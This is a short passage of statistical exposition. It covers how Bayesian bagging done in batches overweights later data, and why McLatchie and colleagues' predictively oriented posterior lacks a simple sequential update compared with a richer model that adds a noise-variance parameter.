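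That difference is small, but bagging in batches can cause serious errors. Bagging the first half of a dataset gives $\theta$ a variance of $10/n$. If the modeller uses the resulting distribution as the prior for the second half, each resampled dataset contributes a likelihood with a variance of only $2/n$, because the model still assumes a noise variance of 1. The final estimate therefore gives the second half five times the weight of the first, although both contain the same amount of information.

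McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that the predictively oriented posterior has no simple rule for updating on a new observation. The modeller has to keep all the data and recompute the posterior each time, which is a minor inconvenience in a single study but a serious problem for a system that learns every day. Adding the noise variance as a parameter avoids this, because the larger model can still be updated with Bayes' rule. This is a good reason to try a richer model first when the modeller can identify what is missing.
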